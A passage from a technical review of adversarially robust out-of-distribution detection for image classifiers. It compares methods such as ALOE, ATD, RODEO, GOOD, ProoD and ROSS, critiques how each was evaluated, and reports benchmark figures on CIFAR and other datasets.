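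ODIN is a variant of softmax confidence that uses a very high temperature and shifts each input slightly toward higher confidence before scoring it. With ODIN scoring, replacing plain outlier exposure with ALOE raised AUROC from 34.29% to 92.69% on CIFAR-10 and from 20.02% to 66.61% on CIFAR-100. The paper's headline improvements of 58.4% and 46.59% are these differences in percentage points.

That comparison is between ALOE and a detector with no adversarial training. ALOE also beat AOE, which differs only in leaving the outliers unaltered, by about 13 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on CIFAR-100. These are still real gains, though Chen and colleagues ran each experiment only once. ALOE did less well at the operator's threshold than at ranking inputs. Under attack, even the best version accepted 41.59% of novel inputs on CIFAR-10 and 88.50% on CIFAR-100. At a perturbation size of 4/255, ALOE's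 FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 82.53%.

### The re-test at 8/255

In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) argued that earlier defences used too small a perturbation budget. They said a detector should withstand changes of 8/255 because images still look the same to a person after such changes. They trained the earlier defences with this larger budget and ran PGD directly against each detection score.

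The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over eight OOD datasets, with one score for each network. HAT is a variant of adversarial training that loses less accuracy on clean images. OSAD adds denoising layers and trains the network to reconstruct the clean image from the attacked one. OpenMax computes a score by recalibrating the logits with a fitted probability model. The last row is the replacement that Azizmalayeri and colleagues proposed.

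| Detector | CIFAR-10, no attack | Attack on familiar | Attack on novel | Attack on both | CIFAR-100, attack on novel | CIFAR-100, attack on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, softmax (no defence) | 97.5 | 44.8 | 17.2 | 0.2 | 12.9 | 0.2 |
| Adversarial training, OpenMax | 80.5 | 46.8 | 50.8 | 20.8 | 35.0 | 13.2 |
| HAT, OpenMax | 82.1 | 61.3 | 64.8 | 41.5 | 46.2 | 26.3 |
| OSAD, OpenMax | 82.7 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 25.1 | 33.0 | 12.3 |
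| AOE, softmax | 78.0 | 54.4 | 52.7 | 28.5 | 32.4 | 15.7 |
| ALOE, softmax | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 | 31.7 | 12.7 |
| ATOM | 98.3 | 15.6 | 44.7 | 6.7 | 72.8 | 8.5 |
| ATD | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 | 73.9 | 55.3 |

When the attack alters both ordinary and novel inputs, every earlier defence does worse than guessing. The paper's claim that almost all of them fail is based on this test, which is the harshest because it in effect doubles the budget and requires an attacker who can alter ordinary users' inputs. Azizmalayeri and colleagues say in an appendix that altering only one kind of input is more reasonable in practice. For evasion, the relevant results are those where the attack alters only novel inputs. In these, several defences on CIFAR-10 score slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, so "worse than guessing" overstates the failure. ALOE, for example, is hardly better than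 guessing at 53.8%.

I find the comparison between AOE and ALOE more damaging than the headline.

Perturbed outliers were ALOE's main new ingredient, and at 1/255 they added 13 points on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, with the softmax score, they add about one point when the attack alters only novel inputs and almost nothing when it alters both novel and in-distribution inputs. On CIFAR-100, ALOE does slightly worse than AOE in both columns.

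Part of the gap between the two papers has other causes. The re-test lists Food-101, a set of photographs of dishes, as its outlier training data. That set is much narrower than 80 million pictures from the web. Even without an attack, ALOE's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 84.3% in the re-test but 98.34% in the original. *RODEO* later re-tested ALOE and obtained 97.8% without an attack and 5.0% with one. The three papers, which come from two research groups, have therefore tested rather different versions of ALOE.

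ATOM, a 2021 method, searches a large pool of outliers for the most informative ones and perturbs only outliers during training. As expected, on CIFAR-100 it handles attacks on novel inputs much better than attacks on familiar ones. It nearly matches ATD when the attack alters novel inputs, but its AUROC falls to 8.9% when the attack alters familiar ones. On CIFAR-10, it does worse than random guessing even when the attack alters novel inputs.

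### Attacks on the wrong target

OSAD had looked robust only because its developers tested it with an attack on the classifier. Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran that attack and their own on the same network, with the same perturbation budget. The attack on the classifier cut classification accuracy to 41.9% but lowered the detection AUROC only from 82.7% to 81.3%. Their own attack, which used PGD against the detection score, lowered AUROC to 54.4% and left classification accuracy at 77.7%.

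A defence can also look strong because its gradients don't help the attacker find the harmful perturbations that exist. Attacks that use gradients from other networks help to expose this. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested ATD with perturbations made on seven other detectors, and the most damaging of these reduced its AUROC to 86.5%. Direct PGD lowered AUROC far more, as one would expect if ATD's gradients are informative. The team also ran PGD against ATD for 100 steps, after finding that the results settled by about 50, and ran AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and keeps the most damaging result for each image. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack lowered AUROC by at most half a point more than PGD.

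### ATD

The adversarially trained discriminator, or ATD, no longer derives its score from a classifier's confidence. It has a separate network, the discriminator $D$, which outputs the probability that an input is familiar. A second network, the generator $G$, turns random noise $z$ into artificial outliers and trains to make $D$ accept them. With $f$ for a fixed network that extracts features from an image, the objective is

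$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{D_{in}} \log \min_{\delta} D(f(x+\delta)) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{D_{out}} \log\big(1-\max_{\delta} D(f(x+\delta))\big) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{z} \log\big(1-D(G(z))\big).$$

The first term uses the perturbation that makes a familiar image look most novel, and the second uses the perturbation that makes a real outlier look most familiar. The third uses generated outliers without PGD perturbations. Azizmalayeri and colleagues reason that these outliers are already adversarial because the generator is trained to fool the discriminator. They report that perturbing these outliers as well made the results worse, and attribute this to instability, since the generated outliers keep changing during training.

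The generator also produces feature vectors rather than images. These have far fewer dimensions, so the generator can cover more of the space of possible outliers. The feature extractor $f$ is a classifier made robust with HAT, with its last layer removed.

ATD's robustness depends most on its extractor, which is never trained on outliers, though the discriminator also contributes. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues replaced the extractor with an ordinarily trained one, AUROC with both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs under attack fell from 69.3% to 2.9%. When they kept the adversarially trained extractor but trained the discriminator without attacks, AUROC fell only to 51.1%. A version that worked directly on images reached 56.0%.

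With a perturbation budget of 4/255 and both in-distribution and novel inputs under attack, ATD reached an AUROC of 88.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 63.3% for the best earlier defence. On TinyImageNet, which has more classes and more varied pictures, ATD reached 63.5% at the same budget. These are large improvements in AUROC, but Li, Chang and Chen (2025) point out in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* that the ATD paper does not report FPR95. When they measured it on CIFAR-10, ATD accepted 27.46% of novel inputs without an attack and 57.04% under their PGD attack.

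### Why the choice of outliers matters

Training can only cover perturbations of the outliers it includes, and no collection includes everything that might arrive after deployment. *RODEO* tested how much the choice of outliers matters by retraining ALOE and ATD with different sets. Both were notably worse at separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, especially under attack, when the outliers were house numbers, handwritten digits or random noise instead of TinyImageNet images, which are closer to CIFAR-10.

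The paper explains the effect with a simple model. Suppose familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and novel test inputs follow the same distribution centered at 4. A detector trained on familiar inputs and outliers puts its boundary halfway between those two groups. The attacker can move any input by 0.5.

If the training outliers also lie around 4, the boundary is at 2, and the attacker gets 6.7% of novel inputs accepted. If they lie around 6, the boundary moves to 3 and 31% are accepted. If they lie around 8, the boundary moves to 4 and 69% are accepted. Outliers farther from the in-distribution data are easier to separate from it in training, but the resulting detector accepts more of the attacker's inputs.

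Outliers also need to surround the familiar data. If they all lie on one side of it, the detector learns a flat boundary on that side and accepts novel inputs on the opposite side, even without any perturbation. *RODEO* proves that, in the same idealised model, spreading outliers evenly over a sphere around the familiar data removes this failure. Real images don't follow such distributions, so the proof explains the direction of the effect but not its size.

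RODEO generates outliers from the familiar images so that they are both close and varied. It starts with the name of a familiar class, such as "screw", and looks up words with similar meanings, such as "nail". It adds descriptions of damaged versions, such as "broken screw", and drops words too close to the original. It then adds noise to a real picture of a screw and runs a diffusion model, an image generator that removes noise in steps. CLIP steers each step toward the new description. The amount of added noise varies at random, so some pictures change a little and others a lot. A final filter discards pictures that CLIP still matches too well with the original name. The detector is a classifier with one extra class for the generated outliers, and adversarial training covers all the classes.

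*RODEO* then compared sources of outliers with the training method held fixed. The familiar data in these tests came from a single class. Each cell gives AUROC in per cent, without an attack and under 1,000 steps of PGD on both familiar and outlier inputs. The attack budget was 8/255 for the small images in CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits) and 2/255 for larger images such as the head scans.

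| Outliers | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Head CT scans | Mean of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 64.4 / 15.2 | 60.1 / 11.6 | 59.0 / 0.5 | 54.8 / 7.1 |
| ImageNet photographs | 87.3 / 69.3 | 90.0 / 42.8 | 61.8 / 1.3 | 76.6 / 36.5 |
| Dream-OOD (generated) | 58.2 / 24.7 | 80.5 / 51.4 | 69.9 / 1.2 | 62.4 / 22.7 |
| RODEO (generated) | 87.4 / 70.2 | 99.4 / 94.6 | 87.3 / 68.6 | 85.1 / 65.6 |

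On CIFAR-10, where ordinary photographs are already close to the familiar data, the elaborate generation process gained less than one point over ImageNet. On head scans, it raised robustness from none to a usable amount. Dream-OOD did badly even though its generator was trained on five billion samples, so a powerful generator isn't enough if its pictures are in a different style.

The comparison with ATD shows the same pattern. With all of CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, RODEO reached 69.5% under attack and ATD 69.1%, not a meaningful difference. With CIFAR-100, RODEO reached 64.7% and ATD 54.8%. An operator whose data look like everyday photographs may therefore gain little from generating outliers, while one with medical images probably needs them.

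### SaGD and its test

Li and colleagues object to using outliers at all, because large auxiliary sets take a lot of resources to use and nobody knows which outliers to include. Their detector, SaGD, trains only on familiar images and adversarially perturbed versions of them. It maps each image into two curved spaces, one spherical and one hyperbolic, and training pulls images of the same class together in both. The detector's score depends on the distance from an input to its $k$-th nearest training image.

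Adversarial training tends to produce a loss that changes steeply with the weights, which makes training unstable. SaGD counters this with sharpness-aware minimisation. Each update first moves the weights a short way in the direction that increases the loss most, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This favours weights around which the loss stays low.

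SaGD's AUROC on CIFAR-10, averaged over a clean test and five attacks at 8/255, was 94.83%, 7.47 points above ATD's 87.36%. Its FPR95 was 27.68%, compared with 42.59% for ATD. On CIFAR-100, SaGD's AUROC was 10.18 points higher than ATD's.

These figures are weak evidence of robustness to evasion. The attacks came from TorchAttacks, a library of attacks on classifiers, and the results look like those of attacks aimed at the classifier rather than the detection score. One of the five, the Carlini–Wagner attack, left SaGD with an AUROC of 95.80%, slightly higher than the 95.77% it had without an attack. An undefended detector from the same paper, with the same two spaces and a Mahalanobis score, also beat ATD, averaging 90.23% over the six conditions. It kept 87.81% under PGD, whereas undefended detectors fell close to zero at this budget in tests that targeted the detection score.

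SaGD may still be a good detector. On clean inputs, its FPR95 was 5 points lower than ATD's on CIFAR-10 and about 12 points lower on CIFAR-100. But its lead under attack needs a new test in which PGD follows the gradient of the nearest-neighbour distance.

In the paper's own test, the choice of training attack had the largest effect. SaGD trains with Jitter, an attack that rescales the network's outputs, adds noise to them and shrinks the perturbation once it succeeds. When Li and colleagues trained with PGD instead, average AUROC fell to 71.66%. Removing the sharpness-aware step lowered AUROC by only 0.35 points but raised FPR95 by 4.67 points.

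### One-class detection

In one-class detection, the developer has examples of only one kind of thing, such as defect-free screws, with no class labels or outliers. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (Lo, Oza and Patel, 2021) studies autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short internal code and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on one class should reconstruct that class well and everything else badly, so a large reconstruction error marks an input as novel.

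An attacker can increase the reconstruction error of a familiar image to cause a false refusal, or reduce the error of a novel image to cause a false acceptance. Lo and colleagues tested with both attacks, and criticised two earlier evaluations, one for perturbing only familiar inputs and the other for perturbing only novel ones. But they had only familiar images for training, so their adversarial training covered only attacks that increase the error. It therefore didn't prepare the network for the false acceptances that an evader wants.

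Their defence, PrincipaLS, tries to make up for this through the network's structure. It applies principal component analysis to the internal code, keeping only the directions in which the data vary most. The first stage reduces the code's many channels to one, and the second keeps a few spatial patterns. Both use components learned in training, which a perturbation at test time can't change. In the paper's example, a network trained on the digit 8 turns any input into something like an 8, so a perturbed 3 still has a large reconstruction error because the output doesn't resemble the input.

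A classifier could not discard so much information, since it has to tell many classes apart. Lo and colleagues report consistent gains across eight attacks, five datasets and seven detectors. PrincipaLS did worse in *RODEO*'s later test, where its AUROC at 8/255 was 76.4% on handwritten digits but only 23.6% on CIFAR-10, and its mean over eleven datasets was 31.7%. Forcing every input into one shape seems to work for digits, which have simple shapes, but not for photographs.

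In *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*, Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025) instead made outliers from the familiar images. Their method, COBRA, applies at least two severe distortions to each image, such as cutting it into a jigsaw, rotating it or pasting one part over another. It needs no outside images, class names or pretrained generator.

Some distorted images are still normal. A rotated screw is still a screw, and training the detector to reject it would cause false refusals. To avoid this, COBRA trains a small network to recognise which distortion an image has undergone, then uses the network's internal features to model what normal images look like. COBRA distorts the original again unless the distorted image is among the least likely 5% under that model.

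COBRA trains with a contrastive loss, which pulls two mild variants of the same image together and pushes different images apart. In a batch with two normal screws, A and B, and their distorted versions, A′ and B′, the usual loss pushes A away from B as well as from A′ and B′, although A and B are both normal. Under adversarial training, this also diverts perturbations away from the boundary between normal and abnormal. COBRA adds a penalty for similarity between A and A′, which belong on opposite sides of that boundary. Mirzaei and colleagues report a 26.1% improvement in AUROC under attacks that target the anomaly score on both normal and abnormal images. How far this improvement carries over to real defects depends on whether they resemble the distortions.

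### What robustness costs

Robust detectors usually perform worse on unaltered inputs. On CIFAR-10, ATD had a clean AUROC of 94.3%, compared with 99.5% for an undefended vision transformer with a Mahalanobis score. In the one-class tests, RODEO averaged 83.7% without an attack, and the best undefended method averaged 90.1%. Under attack, RODEO averaged 63.5% and the undefended method 3.7%. *RODEO* argues that a slight loss is acceptable where robustness is crucial, and these averages support that view for an operator who expects attackers.

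Industrial inspection is a clear exception. On MVTec-AD, the undefended detector PatchCore had a clean AUROC of 99.6%, while RODEO had 61.5%. Under attack with perturbations of only 2/255, RODEO's AUROC was 14.9%. A factory that switched to RODEO would lose almost all of its ability to find ordinary defects, and an attacker could still make the detector rate most defective items as more normal than sound ones.

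The classifier behind the detector can also lose accuracy. ALOE lowered accuracy only from 94.08% to 93.89% on CIFAR-10, but by 3.64 points on CIFAR-100. These figures are for training with a perturbation budget of 1/255, and larger budgets generally reduce accuracy more.

Adversarial training also takes much more computation. Every PGD step needs its own gradient, so training with ten steps, as RODEO does, takes about eleven gradient computations per update instead of one. RODEO also runs its diffusion model for every outlier. ATD needs less computation because its extractor is hardened only once. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained the extractor in about 9 hours and the rest in 5, on a single consumer graphics card. Thorough testing also takes a lot of computation. *RODEO*'s PGD test used 1,000 steps from each of ten random starting points, or 10,000 gradients per image.

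#### Robustness on familiar and novel inputs

A defence that makes a detector more robust on novel inputs can make it less robust on familiar ones, or the reverse. In the simple model with novel inputs around 4, training on outliers around 2 would put the boundary at 1. The detector would then accept only 0.6% of perturbed novel inputs, but it would reject 31% of perturbed familiar ones.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained small networks on points in a plane. Attacking the familiar points during training pushed the boundary outwards, and attacking the outliers pulled it in. They therefore warn that ATD's weight $\alpha$, which sets the balance between real and generated outliers, must be chosen carefully.

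A detector would have to trade robustness on familiar images against robustness on novel ones only if a familiar and a novel image lay within twice the perturbation budget of each other, because the same altered image could then come from either. At a budget of 8/255, their pixel values could differ by at most 16 brightness steps, and photographs of different things almost always differ by more. One detector could therefore, in principle, be robust on both kinds of image. The trade-off in current detectors comes from limited training data and imperfect features, and ATD's improvement on both kinds at once suggests that it can be reduced further.

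## Smoothed scores and guaranteed bounds

The robustness figures for ALOE, ATOM and ATD all come from searches for harmful perturbations, and a better search could lower any of them. ATOM's developers trained it against perturbations of 8/255 and reported almost perfect robustness. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) attacked the released ATOM networks with perturbations of at most 0.01, or about 2.5/255. Across four sets of novel images, AUROC fell to between 8.6% and 40.0% for the CIFAR-10 network and to between 0.2% and 15.0% for the CIFAR-100 network.

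Flat scores probably explain part of the difference. Training a network to give low confidence around outliers can make the score constant there. If every ReLU unit in one layer outputs zero, the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow, even when a high-confidence region lies elsewhere within the perturbation budget. Meinke and colleagues therefore started their attacks from several points, including a lower-contrast copy of each image, and added Square Attack with 5,000 queries.

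A proof gives an upper bound on the score an outlier can reach under any perturbation within the budget, whereas an attack gives only a lower bound on that maximum. Replacing each outlier's score with its upper bound gives a guaranteed AUROC. The true worst-case AUROC lies between this figure and the AUROC under attack. If a detector has no useful upper bound, its guaranteed AUROC is 0%.

### Interval bounds and GOOD

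GOOD, a training method from Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, computes its caps by interval bound propagation. It starts with the interval from $x_i-\epsilon$ to $x_i+\epsilon$ for each pixel value. It then works through the network layer by layer, calculating an interval that must contain the output of each unit:

$$\overline{z}_{l} = \sigma\big(W_+\,\overline{z}_{l-1} + W_-\,\underline{z}_{l-1} + b\big), \qquad \underline{z}_{l} = \sigma\big(W_+\,\underline{z}_{l-1} + W_-\,\overline{z}_{l-1} + b\big).$$

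Here $W_+$ and $W_-$ contain the layer's positive and negative weights, and $\sigma$ is the ReLU. The upper bound combines positive weights with the highest possible inputs and negative weights with the lowest.

Suppose a unit computes $2x_1 - 3x_2 + 0.5$ from two pixels with values 0.5 and 0.4. Its normal output is 0.3. With a budget of 0.1, the highest possible value is $2(0.6) - 3(0.3) + 0.5 = 0.8$. The lowest is $2(0.4) - 3(0.5) + 0.5 = -0.2$, which the ReLU turns into 0. The output therefore lies between 0 and 0.8.

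Now suppose the layer contains a second, identical unit, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but the interval calculation treats the units as independent and gives a range from −0.8 to 0.8. This overestimation tends to build up with depth, so GOOD uses fairly shallow networks.

At the last layer, GOOD computes an upper bound $u_{kl}$ on how far logit $k$ can exceed logit $l$. The softmax confidence then satisfies

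$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{Conf}(x+\delta) \;\le\; \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_l e^{-u_{kl}}}.$$

With ten classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 1, the cap is $1/(1+9e^{-1})$, or about 23%. If the limit on these differences is 5, the cap is 94%, which rules out very little.

GOOD's training loss has the usual classification term for familiar images and a second term for outliers, $\log(1 + u^2/2)$, where $u$ is the largest of the bounds $u_{kl}$. The second term uses a logarithm because $u$ can be several orders of magnitude larger than the classification loss. Bitterwolf and colleagues raise the budget and the weight of the second term gradually, because applying both in full from the start makes the network give a uniform prediction for every input.

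The outliers come from 80 Million Tiny Images. Even after Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the CIFAR pictures, the collection still contained objects from CIFAR-10's classes, and forcing low confidence on these also lowers confidence on familiar images. The variant GOOD₈₀ applies the cap only to the 80% of outliers in each batch that are easiest to bound, and trains on the rest without perturbations. With CIFAR-100 as the novel data, switching from full GOOD (GOOD₁₀₀) to GOOD₈₀ raised the clean AUROC from 70.0% to 85.6% but lowered the guaranteed AUROC from 54.2% to 42.3%.

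The budgets range from 0.3 (about 76 brightness steps) for handwritten digits to 0.01 for CIFAR-10. The last three columns give AUROC in per cent.

| Network | Familiar data | Novel data | Budget | No attack | Under attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD₁₀₀ | Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 0.3 | 99.0 | 53.8 | 3.3 |
| GOOD₁₀₀ | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 99.7 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
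| GOOD₈₀ | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |

For house numbers, the proof is nearly as strong as one could want at a budget close to 8/255. For digits and letters, it is inconclusive because the true worst case could be anywhere from 3.3% to 53.8%. On CIFAR-10, the worst case is certainly worse than guessing.

Meinke and colleagues later tested the released GOOD₈₀ network for CIFAR-10 with a different set of attacks at the same budget. They measured an AUROC of 63.9% under attack, almost 16 points higher than in the original test, so the later search must have missed many of the harmful perturbations. The guaranteed AUROC they computed was 42.5%, nearly the same as before. The same three researchers wrote both papers and worked hard on the attacks each time, so the discrepancy is a good argument for proofs.

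GOOD₈₀ classified CIFAR-10 with 90.1% accuracy, the same as an ordinarily trained network of the same design. For comparison, Bitterwolf and colleagues cite an interval-bound method that certifies the class of familiar images and reached only 71.2% accuracy at a perturbation radius of 2/255. Certifying a detector against evasion is easier because it only requires capping the confidence on outliers. But better network designs reach about 95% on CIFAR-10, and GOOD can't use them because their interval bounds are too loose.

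### ProoD's separate discriminator

Meinke and colleagues avoid this limit by dividing the work between two networks. A small discriminator estimates the probability $p(i\mid x)$ that an input is in-distribution, and an ordinary classifier of any design estimates the class probabilities $p(y\mid x,i)$. Their detector, ProoD, combines the two:

$$p(y\mid x) = p(y\mid x,i)\,p(i\mid x) + \frac{1}{K}\big(1-p(i\mid x)\big).$$

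The second term spreads the remaining probability evenly over the $K$ classes. An attacker may be able to push the classifier's confidence all the way to 1, but no further, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} p(y\mid x+\delta) \;\le\; \frac{K-1}{K}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} p(i\mid x+\delta) + \frac{1}{K}.$$

ProoD needs interval bounds only for its discriminator. With ten classes, if the discriminator's in-distribution probability is bounded by 0.2 everywhere within the perturbation budget, ProoD's confidence is at most $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28$.

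The discriminator has five layers. It trains on unaltered familiar images and on interval upper bounds on its output around outliers, so it learns to resist attacks that make outliers look familiar, but not attacks that make familiar images look like outliers. Meinke and colleagues then freeze its weights and train the classifier on the combined output, using ordinary outlier exposure. Clean outliers are detected mostly through the classifier's low confidence, and the discriminator matters mainly when an attack has fooled the classifier.

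The discriminator's training treats familiar images and worst-case outliers as equally common, which makes its probabilities low even for many familiar images. Meinke and colleagues therefore add a constant $\Delta$ to the discriminator's raw output (the logit) before training the classifier. For CIFAR-10 they use $\Delta = 3$, which multiplies the odds of being in-distribution by $e^3$, or about 20. This improves detection on clean inputs but weakens the guarantee. In the example above, the discriminator's maximum probability rises from 0.2 to about 0.83, and the cap on confidence rises from 0.28 to 0.85.

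The table gives ProoD's AUROC in per cent. Restricted ImageNet consists of larger photographs of nine types of animal.

| Familiar data | Novel data | No attack | Attack, 0.01 | Guaranteed, 0.01 | Guaranteed, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.8 | 46.8 | 46.1 | 39.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 98.3 | 54.1 | 53.3 | 46.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 76.6 | 17.4 | 17.3 | 13.7 |
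| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 96.9 | 58.0 | 57.5 | 42.8 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Aircraft | 99.8 | 67.9 | 67.4 | 57.0 |

ProoD's classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.99%, against 94.91% for plain outlier exposure, so the "almost for free" in the title is fair on accuracy. Its attacked and guaranteed AUROCs at 0.01 are nearly equal, so no stronger attack could lower the AUROC much further. At 8/255, GOOD₈₀ retrained with the same outliers had a guaranteed AUROC of 37.5% on CIFAR-100 and 38.6% on house numbers, slightly below ProoD on both.

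These guarantees are still low, and most of those at 8/255 are below the 50% that guessing would give, though far above the near-zero scores of undefended detectors under attack. ATD averaged 86.2% on CIFAR-10 when attacks at 8/255 altered only novel inputs. That figure is not a guaranteed bound and comes from different test sets, but the gap is large enough that an operator might reasonably prefer ATD to a detector with a guarantee.

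ProoD also fixes the confidence problem far from the training data. Meinke and colleagues force all the weights in the discriminator's last layer to be negative. They prove that, under a mild condition on the network, scaling an input up without limit drives $p(i\mid x)$ to 0 and confidence to $1/K$.

### Guarantees at the operator's threshold

A guaranteed AUROC counts every pair in which a familiar image scores above an outlier's cap. To guarantee a rejection, the cap must be below the threshold that admits 95% of familiar images, which can be low because some of those images have quite low confidence. For example, an outlier with a cap of 0.85 is certain to rank below a familiar image that scores 0.99, but if the threshold is 0.7, the detector isn't guaranteed to reject it.

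In Meinke and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, ProoD's guaranteed upper bound on FPR95 was 99.9% for CIFAR-100 and 100% for the other three sets of novel images. Attacks came close to these bounds, getting at least 98.7% of the outliers accepted on every set. The proof therefore gives no practical protection to an operator who sets the threshold in the usual way.

According to the paper, no current method, including ProoD, gives useful bounds on FPR95. Its results for the discriminator alone are slightly better than this suggests, with a guaranteed FPR95 between 63.7% and 67.8% for flowers, aircraft and cars on Restricted ImageNet. But even without an attack, the discriminator accepted more than half of those images, whereas the full ProoD system accepted 18.5% of the flowers and almost none of the aircraft or cars. An operator who used the discriminator alone would therefore get a weak guarantee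 but much worse detection when there is no attack.

The proof also holds only around the images for which someone has computed a cap. The test sets, which contained at most 1,000 novel images each, suggest what caps to expect for similar images, but a new kind of outlier may have a cap close to 1.

### PRO, which lowers every score

GOOD and ProoD both require new training with suitable outliers. ProoD's discriminator can work with an existing classifier, with slightly weaker guarantees. Training the discriminator for CIFAR took about 16 hours on one graphics card. Other methods leave the network unchanged and change only how the detector computes its score.

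*Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRO, which attacks every input with a few small gradient steps that lower its score, then keeps the lowest score it finds. The score should fall less for familiar images than for novel ones, because training has made the network more stable around familiar images. With no attacker present, applying PRO to GEN, a score based on how widely the softmax probabilities are spread, cut the average FPR95 on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 41.04% to 29.60%.

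PRO helps much less against evasion, in which the attacker raises the scores of novel inputs. In Stoica and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PRO with the GEN score had an AUROC of 10.54% against evasion, compared with 55.99% when the attack lowered the scores of familiar inputs. PRO can't lower those familiar inputs' scores much further, but it still lowers the scores of the unaltered novel images. Against evasion, it would have to bring the raised scores back down, and a few small steps are not enough to do that.

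In principle, if PRO could find the true minimum score within the attacker's budget, an altered outlier could never score higher than the original, because the original always lies within that budget of the altered image. But PRO would then lower the score of every familiar input as much as a full-strength attack would. For softmax confidence on CIFAR-10, such attacks reduced AUROC to 27.89% at 8/255, so the guaranteed AUROC could be no higher than that. This is a good reason to use PRO on an adversarially trained network, which Chen, Yeh and colleagues recommend for other reasons.

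### ROSS and the stability of a score

ROSS, the smoothing defence that Stoica and colleagues proposed, replaces PRO's directed steps with random noise. For each input it does the following:

1. It makes 25 copies, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1.
2. It computes an existing score, such as energy, for every copy.
3. It takes the median, $S_{med}$, as the smoothed score.
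4. It measures instability by the median absolute deviation, $\sigma_{med}$, which is the median distance of the 25 scores from $S_{med}$.
5. It adds a bonus for stability if $S_{med}$ exceeds a threshold $S_{95}$, which 95% of held-out familiar images pass.

The final score is

$$S_{ROSS} = \min(S_{95}, S_{med}) + \max(0,\, S_{med}-S_{95})\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\sigma_{med}}\right),$$

with $\lambda = 0.05$. Suppose $S_{95}$ is 0.6 and two inputs both have a median of 0.8. If the first has an instability of 0.01, it scores $0.6 + 0.2 \times 6 = 1.8$. If the second has an instability of 0.1, it scores only $0.6 + 0.2 \times 1.5 = 0.9$. An input with a median of 0.5 keeps its score of 0.5, however stable it is.

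The threshold matters because some very unfamiliar images get scores that are low but steady. Dividing the median by the instability without a threshold gave an average AUROC of 39.02% on clean CIFAR-10 tests with the GEN score. ROSS reached 84.72%, compared with 83.73% for the median alone.

By the formula, an input scores above $S_{95}$ after the bonus if and only if its median was already above $S_{95}$, so a detector that used $S_{95}$ as its threshold would accept the same inputs with or without the bonus. Yet Stoica and colleagues report that ROSS lowered FPR95 from 53.79% to 45.77%. Under the formula, this is possible only if the threshold that admitted 95% of the familiar test images was higher than $S_{95}$, so the gain may depend on how well the held-out images match the test images.

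More noise makes the score harder to attack but less informative. The table shows average AUROC for ROSS with GEN on CIFAR-10, under attacks that raise the scores of novel inputs.

| Noise level | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.15 | 55.65 | 18.94 |
| 0.05 | 89.55 | 66.65 | 43.85 |
| 0.1 | 84.72 | 71.62 | 54.32 |
| 0.25 | 58.84 | 57.21 | 50.46 |

Stoica and colleagues describe the loss of clean performance at a noise level of 0.1 as minimal. That seems generous, since increasing the noise from the lowest level to 0.1 lowers AUROC by more than six points and raises FPR95 from 32.19% to 45.77%.

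At 8/255, the four versions of ROSS had AUROCs from 51.17% (with energy) to 58.81% (with fDBD), compared with 3.24% to 17.86% without ROSS. This is a large improvement, but ROSS still does little better than guessing, and its detectors accepted 81.99% to 93.67% of the altered novel inputs at the usual threshold. On CIFAR-100, AUROC was between 37.54% and 44.72%. ROSS is more useful at 2/255, where every version kept an AUROC above 77% on CIFAR-10.

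ROSS adds little delay because a graphics card can process the 25 copies together. Scoring an image with ROSS took 11.43 milliseconds, compared with 9.6 for plain softmax confidence.

### Did the attack target ROSS?

Stoica and colleagues computed the attack's gradients on the base score, without the noise, the median or the stability bonus. An attacker who knows about ROSS would want a perturbation that raises the scores of most noisy copies, but ordinary PGD may find a narrow peak that the noise removes. The original test of OSAD had a similar flaw.

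In the paper's appendix, Stoica and colleagues respond that the base score gives the attacker the most precise gradient. They cite earlier work in which averaging gradients over random noise, a method called expectation over transformation, helped only when the noise was at least 0.5. They also ran such an attack directly against ROSS on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, with five noisy copies. It was weaker than ordinary PGD, leaving ROSS's AUROC about 3 points higher.

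This partly answers the objection by showing that not every attack aimed at ROSS breaks it at once. But an attacker who knows the defence can always fall back on the ordinary attack, so if an adaptive attack does worse, its search was probably poor. Five noisy copies give only a rough gradient, and the appendix covers only one budget. A fairer test would average over many more copies, take more steps and include a budget of 8/255.

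Stoica and colleagues also argue that ROSS is inherently resistant to gradient-based attacks because it doesn't use gradients itself. This doesn't follow, because the base score is differentiable and an attacker can compute the gradient for each noisy copy even if the defender doesn't.

### Why the median gives no proof at 8/255

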